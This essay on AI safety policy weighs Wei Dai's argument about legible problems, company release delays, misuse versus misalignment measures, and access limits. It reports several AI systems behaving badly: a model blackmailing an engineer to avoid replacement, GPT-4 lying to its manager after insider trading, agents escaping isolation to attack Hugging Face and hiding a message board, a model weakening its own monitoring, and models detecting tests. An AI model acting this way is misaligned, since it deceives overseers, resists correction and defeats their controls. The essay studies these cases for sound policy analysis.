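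The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) had already made a more sweeping argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, they argue that if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful will make that failure worse. They consider the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, but doubt it, because safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. Dai assumes only that leaders overlook some serious problems, not that failure is certain, and he doesn't object to work on those problems.

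Whether solving a visible problem early does harm depends largely on how likely leaders are to wait for the solution. If the risks are small enough to add together, the effect is roughly:

change in risk = q × d − (1 − q) × v

Here q is the chance that leaders would wait, d is the added risk from hidden problems if the system is released earlier, and v is the risk from releasing the system with the visible problem unsolved. Suppose d is 6 percentage points and v is 10. Solving the visible problem early then does harm only if q is above 10/16, or 62.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the formula shows why critics of the argument have focused on its first step.

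### Do leaders wait?

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that legible problems would stop a release. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make leaders release a system even if they knew it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered that his argument still holds for whichever problems "are actually likely to gate deployment". That makes the first step of his argument true by definition, but a researcher then has to predict which problems will stop a release.

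In autumn 2026, two leading companies did delay releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also failed honesty tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused the release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

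These delays support Dai's first step more strongly than his critics might have expected in 2025. They also complicate his division of problems, because unauthorised behaviour and dishonesty are signs of misalignment, and by September some kinds of misalignment had become legible enough to stop a release.

The second step has some support too. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Solving the visible problems may have made it possible to release a model with a less visible one, though OpenAI knew about that problem and published it. Anthropic had earlier withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. MeriTalk's *Anthropic limits release of new AI model over cyber concerns* quotes the company's hope that new safeguards would eventually let users deploy such models "at scale". In April, Anthropic gave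 access to a group of large companies and other organisations, and in October it opened its most capable models to more security professionals who pass its checks, according to Anthropic (2026).

However, holding back a release doesn't protect anyone from harm a model does before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Anthropic partly addressed this problem during its delay by also limiting its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

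### Would the extra time help?

Dai's third step assumes that researchers would use a delay to work on hidden problems. But he also expects problems hidden from leaders to be hidden from many researchers and funders too. If hardly anyone is working on them, a few extra months will achieve little, so solving a visible problem early will do little harm.

Companies can at least use a delay for general safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models, after moving dozens to alignment, security and related work in the preceding months. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

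Work on legible problems may also be a prerequisite for work on the rest. Dai attributes this objection to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In Dai's account, the objection is that researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align models whose work people can't easily judge. Dai replies that researchers should ask whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. This doesn't really answer Christiano, since those problems may have prerequisites of their own.

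Another commenter made nearly the opposite objection, that progress on legible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. The experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems more convincing but not more correct is some evidence for this. It shows how a model can get worse in a hidden way while improving on the measure people see, though it doesn't show that the training did more harm than good.

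The last step of Dai's argument, that making a problem legible is worth nearly as much as solving it, depends on leaders acting once they understand the problem. One reader who replied to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* doubts that they will, and expects markets and governments to adopt only the parts of alignment research that suit them. If that is right, helping leaders understand a problem will change little unless they are also under pressure to act. Dai's argument is also only about existential risk, while legislatures have duties to people whom a deepfake or a cyberattack could hurt this year. The argument therefore gives them little reason to leave visible problems unsolved, though it is a good reason not to treat a model as safe just because those problems have been solved.

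### What legible rules can and can't cover

Legislators write better rules when they know what they want to prevent, which is a practical reason to begin with legible risks. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the research institute LawAI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that a measure is more likely to work the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They do not test this principle, but their examples give it some support. Election deepfakes, for instance, are easy to picture, but federal courts blocked laws on them in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to threaten parody and satire.

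Other familiar harms can also be hard to define precisely. Curl and Rozenshtein mention at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A legislature that can't yet define loss of control might therefore learn from regulating other AI risks first.

Some measures against misuse also work against misalignment. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
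|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops thieves from taking a model and removing its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside computer |
| Independent evaluators inside a company | Can test how much a model helps an attacker | Can look for deception or weakened monitoring |
| Incident reports | Warn others of new attacks | Warn others of unauthorised actions, if the company notices them |
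| Filters on users' requests | Block dangerous help | Do little when no user wants harm |
| Vetting of users | Keeps dangerous models away from likely criminals | Does little when the user is honest |
| Screening of DNA orders | Stops suspicious buyers | Helps only if a model tries to order DNA |

Anthropic's recent changes include several of the shared measures. It is tightening the security of its weights, according to Nolan, and has given outside evaluators "employee-like access", as Johnson reports. The evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and METR, in what models can do on their own. But tighter security protects less well against a misaligned model than against a thief, because a model that does a company's research already has legitimate access to some of its systems.

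Vetting customers fails more completely. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, its user was the UK AI Security Institute, which would presumably pass any such vetting. Filtering requests would also do little about the model that weakens human review to pass its own checks, because nobody asked it to do that.

Protection against misalignment could even increase misuse, which is the main argument of *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025). The paper considers future AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task. A malicious operator can do far more with such a system if it reliably does what its operator wants than if it ignores instructions. The same training methods that make a model helpful can overwrite its safeguards.

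Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung only briefly mention the reverse problem, that protecting against misuse could increase the risk of misalignment. A system that pursues lasting goals of its own could resist criminals who try to misuse it, but it would be more dangerous if those goals were wrong. Similarly, nobody could redirect a perfectly robust model, including developers who had made a mistake. A law that required models to resist retraining by thieves could therefore make them harder for their own developers to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this discussion "necessarily speculative", and they think some methods could avoid the conflict. The possible conflict is a reason to check how a rule against misuse would affect misalignment, but hardly a reason to oppose such rules in general.

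### Rules for dangers nobody has described

A law can cover an unfamiliar danger by defining harm broadly. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill lists several kinds of loss of control, then adds any system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", as Stix and colleagues quote it. Since 1970, American workplace law has similarly required employers to remove "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury, even if no specific rule covers them. But an employer may escape liability for a danger that nobody in the industry knew about, because the hazard was not "recognized".

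Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control could lead to false alarms, cause people to miss early warnings, and make the whole risk seem speculative. How much vagueness matters depends on the definition's legal consequences. If an agency only has to run tests, a false alarm wastes some time, but if companies face criminal penalties, they need to know in advance what is forbidden. Broad definitions are therefore better suited to duties to investigate and report than to bans.

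Another option is for the legislature to set a goal and let an agency write the detailed rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow, and an agency can usually move faster than a legislature. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the most powerful models without a new law. According to Johnson, Amodei has also suggested that Congress let CAISI, the federal AI centre, decide when companies must pause training.

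But a new administration can change an agency's priorities, as happened when the centre's testing turned to "demonstrable risks" in 2025. In the United States, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to grant such powers clearly. And an agency that doesn't understand a danger may settle for paperwork. Quartz reports that Amodei has warned that overreach invites "safety theater". He has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real. Under the Illinois law, a company could pass its audit by following a framework that promises very little.

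Governments and companies can also agree in advance what to do if a model reaches a certain ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may be stuck with ineffective rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Such a capability threshold eases this dilemma because the burdensome part of the rule applies only after a test gives a worrying result. It also doesn't require anyone to predict exactly how a catastrophe would happen. Company frameworks already work this way. But someone still has to choose the right ability to test, models may detect that they are being tested, and companies can rewrite voluntary promises.

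Amodei has proposed a simpler trigger. Nolan reports that developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This rule would require a way to decide which models are significantly more powerful, but no list of dangers. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Two weeks may be too short to notice a problem that develops slowly. OpenAI's agents used their message board for 68 days before the alert that exposed them.

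### Learning from small failures

Reports of near misses can reveal a danger before anyone knows how to describe it. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers, including reports of their own mistakes. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Investigators can use these reports to find patterns in events that seemed unimportant on their own.

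SB 53's clause on deception is a narrow version of this idea for AI. It would work better with a clear account of which small failures count, and the taxonomy by Stix and colleagues could help. They plotted 12 published scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). The least serious category, deviation, covers events below the level of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national emergencies, and would include many near misses. The positions are approximate, however, because they had to use economic damage as a proxy for other kinds of harm.

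A reporting rule also depends on information reaching the right people. At OpenAI, one team discovered the message board, but the news did not reach the leaders who needed to know. A strict deadline for telling the government would not have helped, because the time limit would have started only when the company recognised that it had something to report.

Whistleblower protection gives employees a way around managers who ignore a warning. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for safety work who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. But the danger an employee reports must be "specific and substantial", unless the report concerns a violation of the law. An engineer who discovers that model weights have been stolen could easily meet that test, but one who suspects that hundreds of harmless-looking changes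 have weakened the company's monitoring might not.

### Limiting what a system can reach

*The Loss of Control Playbook* avoids much of the uncertainty about what goals a model might have. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling three things that people can observe: where an organisation uses a system, what tools and resources the system has (its affordances), and what it may do with them (its permissions). For example, an agent that answers email might need access to an inbox but could have permission only to draft replies. An organisation using a system in settings such as power stations, the armed forces or AI research would also examine how one failure could spread to connected systems.

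In the scenario about weakened human review, the company could let copies of the model propose changes to the monitoring software but require people to approve them. Requiring approval protects against both malfunction and misalignment, and nobody has to know the model's goals. Human approval can fail too. Each change in that scenario looked reasonable, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate people into granting more access. Isolation can fail as well. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had isolated their computers.

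Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to push organisations into giving AI more access over time. They think this will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They therefore also recommend emergency plans, constant monitoring and rules on acceptable uses. Their argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities. But their advice to give a system no more access than its task requires is already standard in computer security, and is sensible even if their forecast is wrong.

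### Making a hidden risk easier to picture

Advocates can try to make a danger easier to picture instead of writing rules for one that nobody can picture. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a company that automates its own research. AI kills nearly everyone in one ending, and developers slow down and keep control in the other. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it, yet the administration's AI Action Plan that July treated control mainly as a research topic. A detailed story can reach a senior official without much visible effect on policy. Like any detailed forecast, it may also seem more likely to readers than it is.

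Official reports have begun to use scenarios too. Bengio and colleagues added more specific scenarios and forecasts to their 2026 report to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Several scenarios may be less misleading than a single vivid one, because readers can see that the details are uncertain. However, their addition to the report is not evidence that the scenarios changed anyone's judgment.

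Laboratory demonstrations have the advantage of showing something that actually happened. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research presented an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader for an invented company. The model bought shares on an inside tip and then lied to its manager about why. Officials could recognise insider trading without knowing how models are trained. But governments had negotiated the Bletchley Declaration before the summit, so the demonstration can't explain what they signed.

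A memorable demonstration can also draw attention to a model's behavior and away from the cause. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. A company can train a model not to blackmail people without finding out why it tried. The public would then think the problem was solved, and Dai's worry about false reassurance would apply even to a risk that had just been made legible.

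Crisis exercises require officials to make decisions as a story unfolds. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, and described the experience to Congress the next month. That autumn, the government ordered enough vaccine for every American. By then, the September attacks and the anthrax letters had made the danger seem much more urgent, so no one can say how much the exercise contributed. The effect of exercises about AI is hard to measure for the same reason. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare players' later decisions with those of similar officials who had only read a briefing.

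The clearest case of a story changing an official's priorities is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked his top general a few days later whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. The general investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The directive dealt with break-ins, but not with the film's other danger, a machine that keeps preparing for a war nobody wants after its operators try to stop it.
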